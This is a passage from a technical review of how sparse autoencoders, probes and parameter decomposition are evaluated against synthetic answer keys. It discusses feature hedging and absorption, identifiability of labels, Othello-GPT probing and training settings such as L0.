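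By the same formula, the most frequent 43% of the features supply nearly 99% of the firings. If those are the 43% that TopK found, the features it missed account for about 1% of the firings. They could still matter to a researcher looking for a rare concept, but a score that weights every feature equally would make the SAE look much worse than one weighted by firing frequency.

Differences in firing rates can't explain the results in the constant setting, where each tenth of the features supplies a tenth of the firings. Three designs still explained about 67% of the variance there while recovering almost none of the true features. With 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, an SAE can often select 20 whose directions add up to something close to the input. Korznikov and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis for SAEs on real activations, where versions with decoder directions held near random values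 also reconstructed well. They do not claim to have confirmed it.

### Whether 100 dimensions are enough

An SAE has to identify the 20 or so active features among 3,200 from only 100 numbers. The theory of sparse recovery deals with a simpler version of this problem, in which the directions of all the features are known and only their strengths have to be found. A standard procedure picks the set of strengths with the smallest L1 norm that would produce the observed vector. It fails if a wrong set that also produces the vector has a norm as small as the true one's.

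Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues (2012), in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems*, worked out how many dimensions prevent this when the directions are random. The condition in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* is $n \geq w^2 + 1$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $w$ (the Gaussian width) measures how large a set of changes to the true strengths would lower the norm. For $k$ active features out of $m$, $w^2$ is at most $2k\ln(m/k) + 5k/4$, so it is enough to have

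$$n \geq 2k \ln\frac{m}{k} + \frac{5k}{4} + 1.$$

Applying this to the two synthetic datasets is again an original calculation. For Korznikov and colleagues' data, with $k = 20$ and $m = 3{,}200$, the right-hand side is $203 + 25 + 1$, or about 230 dimensions, but only 100 are available. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, with 16,384 features and 34 active on average, needs about 460 dimensions and has 768.

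The first comparison exaggerates the problem because the bound is loose, and it is sufficient but not necessary for recovery. *Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements* (2014) derives a nearly identical bound, with $2k$ in place of $5k/4$, by substituting a convenient value for a free parameter $\tau$. Choosing the best value of $\tau$ instead lowers the estimate for Korznikov and colleagues' data from 230 to about 135.

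Their strengths are also never negative. A solver that knows this can discard every candidate with a negative strength, so it needs fewer dimensions. The sharper estimate is then

$$\min_{\tau \geq 0} \left\{ k(1+\tau^2) + (m-k)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(g-\tau,\,0)^2\right] \right\},$$

where $g$ is a standard normal variable. For 20 active features this comes to about 117 dimensions, still more than 100 but not by much. Samples with 16 or fewer active features, roughly a fifth of the total, fall below the limit. The corresponding figure for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark is about 250, far below its 768.

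So on most samples in Korznikov and colleagues' data, even a solver with the complete list of true directions could struggle to recover the exact feature strengths. An SAE, which has to compute its latents in a single step, would probably do no better. This would be a serious defect in a test that scored when each latent fires, but their recovery score depends only on directions, and an SAE can learn a direction by averaging over the many samples in which the feature appears. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* adds that, in general, neither recovering the directions nor recovering the activations guarantees the other. TopK's 99.9% score shows that the shortage of dimensions did not prevent an SAE from learning the directions, so the bound doesn't explain why the other three designs failed.

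### The argument from easy data to hard data

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that real features do not fire independently. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because three designs fail even in the simplified setting and a more realistic one "would only increase the difficulty". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's lower-bound argument has the same form, but it starts from the linear representation hypothesis and not from independence, since the features in their benchmark are correlated. Written out, the reasoning is:

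1. The SAE design fails on the synthetic data.
2. The design causes the failure, and not a training choice that researchers could easily change.
3. Real activations are at least as hard to decompose as the synthetic ones, in every respect that affects the design.
4. Therefore the design will also fail on real activations.

The experiment establishes the first premise. TopK's success makes the second uncertain, since the other designs might have succeeded with different training. The argument depends mostly on the third, and the lack of correlation is only one of several ways these data differ from a language model.

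The synthetic data are also harder in how much their directions overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure overlap as each feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature, averaged over all features. Their benchmark has an overlap of about 0.15, the value behind their billion-feature comparison with Gemma-2-2b. Their formula for random directions gives about 0.36 for the data of Korznikov and colleagues, who matched real SAEs in having 32 features per dimension. But overlap depends much more on the number of dimensions than on that ratio, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions and grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features. A model with Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions would need vastly more than a billion features to reach 0.36.

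The synthetic data also have many active features relative to their number of dimensions, which is less than half of what the sparse-recovery bound requires. On Gemma-2-2b, Korznikov and colleagues train SAEs with 73,728 latents, often at an L0 of 160. If the model really had 73,728 features with 160 active at once, the same bound would require about 2,160 dimensions, slightly fewer than the model has.

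Their own results also contradict the premise that realism only adds difficulty. The long-tailed setting, which they describe as more realistic, was harder for TopK, which fell from 99.9% to 43%, but easier for the other three designs. BatchTopK found 3 features in the constant setting and more than 220, at least 7% of the total, in the long-tailed one. Frequent features stand out from the rest, so a design that learns almost nothing when all features are equally common can still learn those.

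A failure on these data therefore doesn't guarantee a failure on a language model. It does show that the three designs can reach 67% explained variance without finding the features. That was Korznikov and colleagues' main point about reconstruction scores, and it doesn't depend on the data being easier than real activations. They mention that the data omit correlation. To test whether correlation makes recovery harder, experiments would need to change the correlation and little else.

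### Correlated features in a narrow SAE

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, tested the smallest possible case, an SAE with one latent and data with two features. The features had perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and had strength 1 whenever they fired. Feature 1 fired on 25% of samples. When feature 2 fired independently, the latent learned feature 1 exactly, and the decoder's constant offset absorbed the average contribution of feature 2.

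They then changed the data so that feature 2 fired only alongside feature 1, on a fifth of the samples where feature 1 was active. The latent now pointed partly towards feature 2, and its cosine similarity to feature 2 was about a quarter of its similarity to feature 1. They call this feature hedging.

A short calculation shows why reconstruction favours it. Suppose the SAE has a single latent direction $l$ of length 1, uses it for both encoding and decoding, and has no offsets. Its reconstruction of an activation $a$ is $(l \cdot a)\,l$, and the squared error is $\|a\|^2 - (l \cdot a)^2$. Minimising the average error means maximising the average of $(l \cdot a)^2$. If $l$ makes an angle $\theta$ with feature 1 in the plane of the two features, that average is

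$$0.2\cos^2\theta + 0.05(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2.$$

At $\theta = 0$, where the latent matches feature 1 perfectly, the average is 0.25 and the error is 0.050. The average is highest at $\tan\theta \approx 0.24$, close to the ratio that Chanin and colleagues observed, where the error is 0.038. The impure direction reconstructs better overall because it recovers a little of feature 2 whenever the two features appear together, though it does slightly worse when feature 1 appears alone. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, since the latent fires on exactly the same samples whether its direction is pure or impure.

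Weaker dependence had more varied effects. When feature 2 could fire alone but was more likely to fire with feature 1, the single latent hedged under a weak L1 penalty and learned feature 1 cleanly under a strong one. When the two features tended not to fire together, the latent picked up a negative component of feature 2, and increasing the penalty did not change this. In both cases, an SAE with two latents learned both true features despite the correlation.

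The problem therefore arises when features are correlated and the SAE has too few latents. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test excludes both conditions, because its features are independent and its SAEs have one latent per feature. Adding mild correlation might have changed little if the SAEs still had one latent per feature. But even very wide SAEs trained on language models appear to miss features, so Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be the norm in those models.

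They tested this on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b by training an SAE on 250 million tokens, adding 64 latents, and training it on another 250 million. They also continued training a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had been hedging by mixing in part of another feature, a new latent that learns that feature should remove the mixed-in part, which shifts the old latent's decoder direction along the new latent's. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift along 64 random directions as a control. The effect was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and shrank as the SAEs grew, but it stayed above zero at every width up to 65,536.

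### Hierarchical features in an SAE that is wide enough

When one feature can fire only if another does, a larger dictionary no longer solves the problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 fired on 25% of samples and each of the others on 5%. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, keeping its overall rate at 5%.

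The SAE still reconstructed the data perfectly, but the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was active, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of both directions. The L1 penalty favours this solution because it is lower when one latent represents both features than when two do, which is also why it favoured combination latents in the compiled fraction model. The researchers call this feature absorption because the more specific latent absorbs the direction of the general one.

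Absorption is easy to miss, since the latent for feature 0 has exactly the right direction and usually fires when it should. Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in a published SAE for Gemma-2-2b. One latent fired on words starting with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81 out of 1, but it did not fire on "short". Another latent fired on variants of "short" and contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with a supervised classifier's direction for that concept was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. On this word, setting the "short" latent to zero affected the model's spelling answer far more than removing any other latent.

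The researchers detected absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. They found the specific pattern their toy experiment had predicted in networks they had not built. In this pattern, a general latent has unexplained gaps that more specific latents fill. This is much better evidence that a synthetic failure transfers than a general claim that realistic data are harder.

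Widening an SAE makes absorption worse but reduces hedging. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by making small groups of latents reconstruct the input on their own, but these groups behave like narrow SAEs, which increases hedging. Neither problem appears in a test with independent features.

### What recovery theory assumes

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed an SAE that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, with no offsets and no sparsity penalty. They assumed that features fire independently, follow the same distribution, and are each zero with probability $S$. They conclude that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse, meaning that $S$ approaches 1.

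Recovery here requires the latents to equal the true feature strengths, apart from their order and any unused latents. When features are arranged in pairs or polygons, as in the 120-degree triangle, an optimal solution uses exactly the true directions but gets the strengths wrong. If the three features in the triangle have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the latents come out as 0.3, 0 and 0, because the features partly cancel. Every decoder direction would still have a perfect cosine similarity with a true direction. Under extreme sparsity, almost every active sample contains only one feature, so nothing cancels and the strengths are correct too.

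Korznikov and colleagues' data are far from this limit. Even in the constant setting, where each of the 3,200 features is inactive on more than 99% of samples, far fewer than one sample in a million has at most one active feature. The theorem also requires that no two directions point even slightly the same way, whereas about half of all pairs of random directions do. So the theory neither predicts the failure of the three designs nor conflicts with TopK's success.

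Cui and colleagues show that an SAE recovers features at extreme sparsity, but their result assumes that the features are independent. The absorption experiment also used rare features, with an average of 0.4 active per sample, and the SAE still failed to recover the hierarchical pair correctly. Sparsity protects against interference between unrelated features, but it doesn't separate a child feature from its parent if the child appears only with the parent, however rare the child is.

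### A benchmark with correlation and hierarchy

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built these dependencies into their benchmark. For each sample, they draw one normally distributed number per feature, with weak correlations between features. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold that sets its overall firing rate. They arrange 10,880 of the 16,384 features in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent does, at most one child of the same parent can fire at a time, and a child fires more strongly when its parent does. The trees imitate nested concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever".

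The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs on language models are also too narrow. The benchmark therefore creates the conditions for both hedging and absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. No design came close to a perfect F1 score, though Matryoshka did best, at about 0.88. Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but did poorly on F1 and MCC.

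As a positive control, supervised classifiers trained on the same activations reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, which shows that a simple linear classifier can read from the activations which features fired. Together with the sparse-recovery estimate of at most 460 dimensions, this makes it unlikely that the SAEs did poorly because the features were impossible to recover. However, the classifiers learned from the true labels, while an SAE has to find the features without them.

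In most of the follow-up experiments, the researchers changed one property of the data at a time:

| Property changed | Main effect on the SAEs |
|---|---|
| Fewer dimensions, so more overlap | Explained variance fell for every design except Matching Pursuit, whose explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell |
| Stronger correlation | Explained variance rose for most designs, F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear trend |
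| More complex correlation patterns | Almost no effect |
| More variable feature strengths | MCC rose and F1 fell for every design |
| Deeper hierarchy | The same ranking of designs as before |

Correlation mattered less than overlap, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that overlap and hierarchy probably overshadowed its effect. This counts against the argument that adding correlation to Korznikov and colleagues' data would be the decisive step towards realism. Stronger correlation made reconstruction easier but made it slightly harder to identify when each feature fires, so whether it makes the task harder depends on the score. None of the changes in the table removes the hierarchy or gives the SAE one latent per feature, so the table can't show how much of the shortfall comes from hierarchy and how much from narrow dictionaries.

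Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is SAE design and training, not the linear representation hypothesis. This is well supported for their data, where the hypothesis holds by construction and the classifiers succeed. They also argue that the results carry over to language models, because the benchmark reproduces patterns researchers had already seen in those models, including Matryoshka SAEs' strong latents despite poor reconstruction. That is evidence of resemblance, though the designers already knew about these patterns. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, the correlation or the hierarchy, so the size of an SAE's shortfall on the benchmark is not an estimate of its shortfall on a real model.

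Korznikov and colleagues later ran their own four designs on the same benchmark. They report explained variance and the average similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent:

| SAE design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Similarity, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Similarity, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
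| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

TopK again recovered features best on the benchmark, where the true features are known, this time with correlation and hierarchy present. This weakens another of their conclusions, that TopK's advantage in the simple test is an artifact of that test. They based it on a TopK SAE trained on Gemma-2-2b, which barely beat versions with components frozen at random values. But they also argue that the scores used in that comparison don't show whether an SAE has found the true features. If so, those scores can't show that TopK's advantage disappeared on Gemma-2-2b.

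Matryoshka came last in Korznikov and colleagues' runs but first, on both MCC and F1, in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. Both groups used the same data, so that can't explain the reversal, but they used different similarity scores and trained differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a loss term, adapted to Matryoshka's nested dictionaries, that revives latents that have stopped firing, while Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their smaller test. Until someone tests these differences separately, neither ranking is good evidence about Matryoshka as a design.

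### When independence makes a test too easy

Real features often depend on one another, so an SAE's success on synthetic features that fire independently is almost no evidence about how SAEs perform on real ones. In the absorption experiment, the same SAE recovered the features perfectly when they fired independently, but made a systematic error when the researchers made one feature depend on another while keeping the firing rates the same.

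A method's failure on independent features can be informative because dependence between features can't explain it. But the data also need enough dimensions, moderate overlap and features that fire often enough to learn. Korznikov and colleagues' data may not meet the first two conditions, and their long-tailed data may not meet the third. In the constant setting, the strongest evidence against the three designs is that TopK succeeded on the same samples.

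With correlated features, a wrong answer counts against the method if the features can still be distinguished from the data and the SAE could have represented the right answer. Absorption meets both conditions because the parent feature fired without its child on 20% of samples and the SAE had a latent for each feature. Hedging also meets them. The SAE learned both correlated features when given a second latent, so the data were sufficient to distinguish them, and the single-latent SAE could have represented one feature cleanly. The narrow dictionary doesn't make hedging a set-up error, because every SAE trained on a language model is probably too narrow, so the conditions the method is meant for have to include narrow dictionaries.

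Perfect correlation, as in the three-feature example, is different because no method could separate the features. As two features get closer to perfect correlation, fewer samples distinguish them, and at some point a failure reflects the data more than the SAE. Supervised classifiers can check for this, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark. If a classifier trained on the same samples can tell two features apart, the data contain the difference; otherwise, the merged latent is weak evidence against the SAE.

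## Whether the labelled answer is the right answer

A supervised classifier can show that activations contain a labelled feature, but not that the label is the best or only way to describe them. The experimenter decides which features go into a testbed, but a different set of features may fit the resulting activations equally well, and the network may compute with yet another set. An answer key is identifiable from the activations if no other set of features would have produced them. When the key isn't identifiable, a method can describe the activations correctly and still get a bad score.

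### Composed features in a toy model

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. They trained a toy network to reproduce four input features after squeezing them through two hidden dimensions. The features came in two pairs, like shape (circle or square) and colour (red or blue). Every sample contained exactly one feature from each pair, and all four combinations were equally likely.

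The network stored circle and square in opposite directions along one axis, and red and blue in opposite directions along the other. If each direction has length 1, a sample with circle at strength $a$ and red at strength $b$ becomes the point $(a, b)$, and a blue square with the same strengths becomes $(-a, -b)$.

The researchers then trained SAEs on these two hidden numbers. In their first dataset, both features in a sample had the same strength, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The SAEs strongly preferred diagonal latents, so that one latent represented "red circle" and none represented "circle" or "red". Only one of five training runs at the main settings found any intended feature. Varying the learning rate and the sparsity weight over two orders of magnitude rarely helped. An extra penalty on the cosine similarity between latents did not help either, because the four diagonals make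 the same angles with each other as the four intended directions. Anders and colleagues concluded that SAEs can find composed features rather than the true ones.

Two commenters disagreed. One argued that finding four other directions was a success, because nothing in the SAE's training data indicated which axes the researchers had chosen. The other pointed out that the sparsity penalty favours the diagonals, just as it favoured combination latents in the compiled fraction model. When two features of equal strength $A$ are active together, the penalty is $2A$ with latents along the axes but only $\sqrt{2}A$ with a single diagonal latent.

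The commenters were right about this dataset, and the loss is only a secondary reason. Every activation lies on one of two diagonal lines. The activations would have been exactly the same if the experimenter had instead used four features, "red circle", "blue circle", "red square" and "blue square", each firing alone at strength $\sqrt{2}A$. No method that uses only the activations could determine which set the experimenter used. A linear classifier trained on the labels would still detect circles perfectly, so a classifier's success doesn't prove that an unsupervised method should have found the same feature.

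The post had already called this dataset contrived, and Evan Anders, the post's first author, agreed in the comments with the criticism that the true features in the data were not the intended ones. The negative result for SAEs on the first dataset was therefore a testbed artifact caused by an incorrect answer key.

The toy network does use the intended features, however. Its output layer computes a separate output for circle from the activation's coordinate along the circle direction. A method that also examined the output weights could therefore find the axes, while methods that look only at activations, such as SAEs, lack the information to do so.

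### The same dispute with independent strengths

In the second dataset, the two strengths in a sample were independent. The SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently than before. The second commenter thought the same defence applied, because the diagonals are the principal components (the directions of greatest variance) of points spread evenly over a square. Anders found this convincing. The analysis below is original and supports only part of the defence.

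The principal-component argument doesn't work, because the activations fill all four quadrants. The variance is 1/3 in every direction, so there are no principal directions to find. The argument about the penalty does work. Latents along the axes cost $a + b$, which averages 1. Diagonal latents need two active units to reconstruct $(a, b)$, with strengths $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $|a-b|/\sqrt{2}$, so their cost is

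$$\frac{(a+b) + |a-b|}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,\max(a,b).$$

The larger of two independent uniform numbers averages 2/3, so the expected cost is $2\sqrt{2}/3$, or about 0.94. Turning the four latents by an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 45 degrees gives an expected cost of

$$\cos\theta + \frac{\sin^2\theta}{3\cos\theta},$$

which falls steadily from 1 to 0.94. Among all the ways of rotating four perpendicular or opposite latents, the intended axes are the most expensive and the diagonals are the cheapest.

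But the activations now contain information about the axes. They fill a square whose sides are parallel to the axes, as a scatter plot would show. The two coordinates are statistically independent when measured along the axes but not along the diagonals. When one diagonal coordinate is close to its maximum of $\sqrt{2}$, both strengths must be close to 1, so the other coordinate must be close to zero. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical technique for finding directions with independent coordinates, would recover the axes from these data.

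This depends on how the experimenter draws the strengths. If the strengths followed the positive half of a normal distribution, the activations would form a cloud that looks the same from every angle. The features would still be independent, but no method could find their axes from the activations.

On the second dataset, the L1 objective misses an answer that can be identified from the data. It is contestable whether this is a method failure. SAEs are designed for sparse features, and here each feature fires on half of the samples. Independence is also only one possible definition of a true feature, and no part of an SAE's objective encourages it. However, the diagonal solution isn't any sparser in the usual sense. Both solutions have two active latents on almost every sample, so the diagonals score better on the L1 objective only because the L1 penalty is an imperfect substitute for counting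 active latents. The result is fair evidence against the L1 penalty but weak evidence about SAEs on sparse data.

Anders and colleagues also ran a version in which 75% of samples contained only one feature. More SAEs found the intended features, but many still did not, and they saw no clear pattern across learning rates and sparsity weights. The same kind of calculation suggests why more SAEs succeeded. When a feature appears alone at strength $a$, the L1 penalty is $a$ with a latent along its axis and $\sqrt{2}a$ with two diagonal latents. The table gives the expected L1 penalties for perfect reconstruction.

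| Dataset | Cost along the axes | Cost along the diagonals | Do the activations identify the axes? | What the SAEs learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 | No | Mostly diagonals |
| Pairs with independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 | Yes | Diagonals almost always |
| Independent strengths, single features on 75% of samples | 0.63 | 0.77 | Yes | Axes in some runs, diagonals in others |

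With independent strengths, the axes have the lower loss once more than about 22% of samples contain only a single feature. At 75%, the intended answer clearly has the lower loss, so an SAE that still learned diagonals probably got stuck during training. Another commenter had noticed a similar problem in the first dataset, where few of the SAEs reached the diagonal solution that minimises the loss, and suspected that the model's tiny size was the cause. Anders replied that larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less often in preliminary runs.

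Scale also changes what an SAE has an incentive to learn. Two shapes and two colours give four features and four combinations, so a dictionary of four latents can represent either set. With 100 shapes and 100 colours, there would be 200 features and 10,000 combinations, and each combination would be rare. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to learn the individual features in that case.

### Othello-GPT and the colour of the pieces

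An experimenter may know exactly what information a trained network needs without knowing how the network stores it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal next moves, with an error rate of 0.01% on games of random legal moves. The researchers wanted to know whether it kept track of the board.

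Li and colleagues used probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. The probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, only a little better than that of probes on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reached an error rate as low as 1.7%. They concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did "not have a simple linear form".

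Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. Instead of labelling each piece black or white, they labelled it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. On the same network, linear probes reached 75% accuracy with the old labels and 99.6% with the new ones.

The relationship between the two sets of labels explains the gap. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a piece belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be $+1$ on black's turns and $-1$ on white's. The piece's colour is then $m \times t$, with $+1$ for black. A linear probe can take a weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ but cannot multiply them, so it fails on colour even when the activations contain both values exactly. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. On black's turns $t$ is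 always $+1$ and colour equals $m$, so a linear probe trained and tested only on those turns should have worked with the original labels.

The linear probes in the first study correctly showed that colour has no single linear direction across all turns. The mistake was to treat colour as the only way of describing the board and conclude that the board had no linear representation. Nanda and colleagues describe their result as adding to the earlier work rather than contradicting it, and the earlier paper's central claim, that the network tracks the board, still holds.

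Changing the labels after a bad result can be an excuse, since a researcher who tries enough labels will eventually find one that a probe can predict. Here the new labels had other evidence besides the better score. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), they are the more natural choice because the rules for legal moves depend only on which pieces belong to the current player and which to the opponent. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

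They then edited the network's activations, adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "theirs" to flip a piece, and checked whether the predicted moves matched the altered board. Without an edit, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors relative to the altered board. Adding the direction reduced this to 0.10, about the same as the earlier study's more complicated method (0.12). This shows that the network uses the direction, not just that a probe can read it.

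Even the better labels, which give the board state, accurately describe what the network represents but do not fully explain how it chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where the probes could read the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use shortcuts when few squares are empty.

### A toy model without the intended mechanism

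An incorrect labelled answer can also make a method look better than it is. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. APD splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, while needing as few of them as possible for any one input. They wanted to test it on a network that computes in superposition, meaning that it performs more computations than it has neurons.

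Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 sparse inputs. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ embedded the inputs in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and its transpose read the outputs back. The obvious solution gives one neuron to each of 50 features and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower error than this solution and seemed to treat all 100 features alike. APD found a separate component for each of the 100 functions, which looked like success on a hard case. But Braun and colleagues suspected that the network depended less on sparse inputs than real computation in superposition should, so they called what it did "compressed computation" instead.

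Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low error to the residual stream. The 100 embedding directions are not exactly perpendicular, so an input that passes through the residual stream leaks slightly into the other outputs. The neurons have to correct the leak, which means that their real target is

$$\text{ReLU}(x_i) + \sum_j M_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad M = I - W_E W_E^{\top}.$$

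The network could reduce its error by fitting part of the mixing term $M$ without computing more than 50 ReLU functions. When the researchers made $M$ smaller, the network's advantage over the simple solution shrank, and without $M$ it disappeared. To check whether $M$ only helped the network find a good solution during training, they trained a network with $M$ and then continued training it without. Its error immediately rose to that of the simple solution or higher. The neurons' directions also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues. A network built directly from $M$, without training, also beat the simple solution, although it did not match all the properties of the trained one.

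The testbed's label came from the task, which called for 100 functions, not from examining how the network solved it. APD's result is much weaker evidence that the method can handle computation in superposition, because this network probably doesn't do any. Other parts of the evaluation still hold because they compare APD with the network itself. For example, removing the components that APD linked to inactive inputs mostly left the output intact, while removing those for active inputs damaged it badly. However, some components also helped compute a second feature.

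Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, later repaired the testbed. They removed the residual connection, so $M$ was zero, and trained the network to minimise the average fourth power of its errors instead of the average square. Errors of 1 on one feature and 0 on another have a lower total than errors of 0.75 on both when squared (1 against 1.125), but a higher total when raised to the fourth power (1 against about 0.63). Training with squared errors still produced the simple solution, which ignores half of the features. Training with fourth powers produced a network that computed all 100 features about equally well, with a loss about 28 times lower than the simple solution's.

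This time the researchers examined the mechanism before proposing the network as a testbed. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's hidden values onto another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the other feature in every case they tried. They also built networks by hand from this description, using designed sets of neurons and only three adjustable numbers. The best had a loss 1.12 times the trained network's. The remaining gap comes from details of the weights that they can't fully explain, so an answer key based on the description would be a close approximation.

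### Supervised feature dictionaries

Nobody can build a large language model's features in, but researchers can derive an approximate answer key from labelled prompts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. They described each prompt by three attributes, which are the name that correctly completes the sentence (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). For each value of each attribute, they computed a vector by averaging the activations over the prompts with that value and subtracting the overall average:

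$$u_{\text{IO}=x} = \mathbb{E}[a(p) \mid \text{IO}(p) = x] - \mathbb{E}[a(p)].$$

Adding the overall average and the three vectors that apply to a prompt approximates the prompt's activation. The researchers call the full set of vectors a supervised feature dictionary.

They tested the dictionary before using it to judge SAEs. First, they replaced the activations of important groups of attention heads with the dictionary's approximations and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name remained. Second, they removed the approximated part of the activations and kept only the remainder, to see whether the model needed the part they had removed. Third, they tried to change one attribute at a time, for instance by subtracting the vector for one name and adding the vector for another. The dictionary did well on all three tests.

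Researchers can then run the same tests on an SAE and compare its scores with the dictionary's, which show what is achievable. The SAE's latents don't have to match the dictionary's vectors, so an SAE that divides the information differently can still score well. Makelov and colleagues found that some recent SAE designs, including TopK, came close to the supervised dictionary when trained on prompts from this task. The same SAEs might have appeared to fail if they had been scored by cosine similarity to the dictionary's vectors.

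The dictionary's quality depends on the attributes used to build it, and Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes a crucial modelling decision. They took theirs from earlier research on the IOI circuit, but no such research exists for most tasks, and identifying the attributes for a new task can take considerable work. Their dictionary also treats every feature as either on or off, which suits names but not properties that vary in strength.

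The averaging guards against one kind of wrong label. Makelov and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the vectors for an attribute shrink to zero if the activations don't represent it linearly. In Othello-GPT, the vectors for black and white pieces would mostly average out, because a black piece belongs to the current player on about half of the turns and to the opponent on the rest.

Two sets of labels can fit the activations equally well. In the toy model of shapes and colours, the average activation is $(0.5, 0)$ for circles, $(0, 0.5)$ for red samples and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for red circles. A dictionary of shapes and colours and a dictionary of their four combinations therefore produce identical approximations for every sample. Using either dictionary to replace or edit activations would give the same results, so these tests can't show which set of labels is right.

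## Whether the method was set up and trained properly

Even with a sound testbed and answer key, a method can fail because the experimenter ran it badly. Whether such a failure counts against the method depends on what settings an ordinary user would have chosen. The experimenter can try many settings and keep the one that best matches the answer key, but a user studying a language model has no answer key and must choose settings using other scores. A failure at bad settings is a set-up error if those scores lead users to good settings, but a flaw in the method as people use it if they lead users to bad ones.

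### Too few active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that an SAE's L0 has a correct value and that an SAE trained with a lower L0 learns the wrong features. Researchers usually treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, in which no reasonably low value is wrong.

In their smallest experiment, five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions each fired on 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features perfectly. The researchers then started the SAE at the correct solution but lowered its L0 to 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it limits the average L0 over a batch. Training moved the SAE away from the correct solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a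 positive component of feature 0. When the correlation was −0.4, they picked up a negative component, and when it was zero, they picked up none.

Because the SAE started at the right answer, this failure can't be a case of training getting stuck somewhere else. The wrong answer has a lower loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for a case with two perpendicular features and two latents, only one of which may fire on each input. Suppose both features have strength 1, latent 2 points along feature 2, and latent 1 tilts from feature 1 towards feature 2 by an angle $\theta$. Feature 1 appears alone with probability $P_1$, and the two appear together with probability $P_{12}$. The average squared error is then

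$$P_1 \sin^2\theta + P_{12}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

At $\theta = 0$, the correct solution, the error is $P_{12}$ and its slope is $-2P_{12}$. Tilting the latent slightly therefore reduces the error if the two features sometimes occur together.

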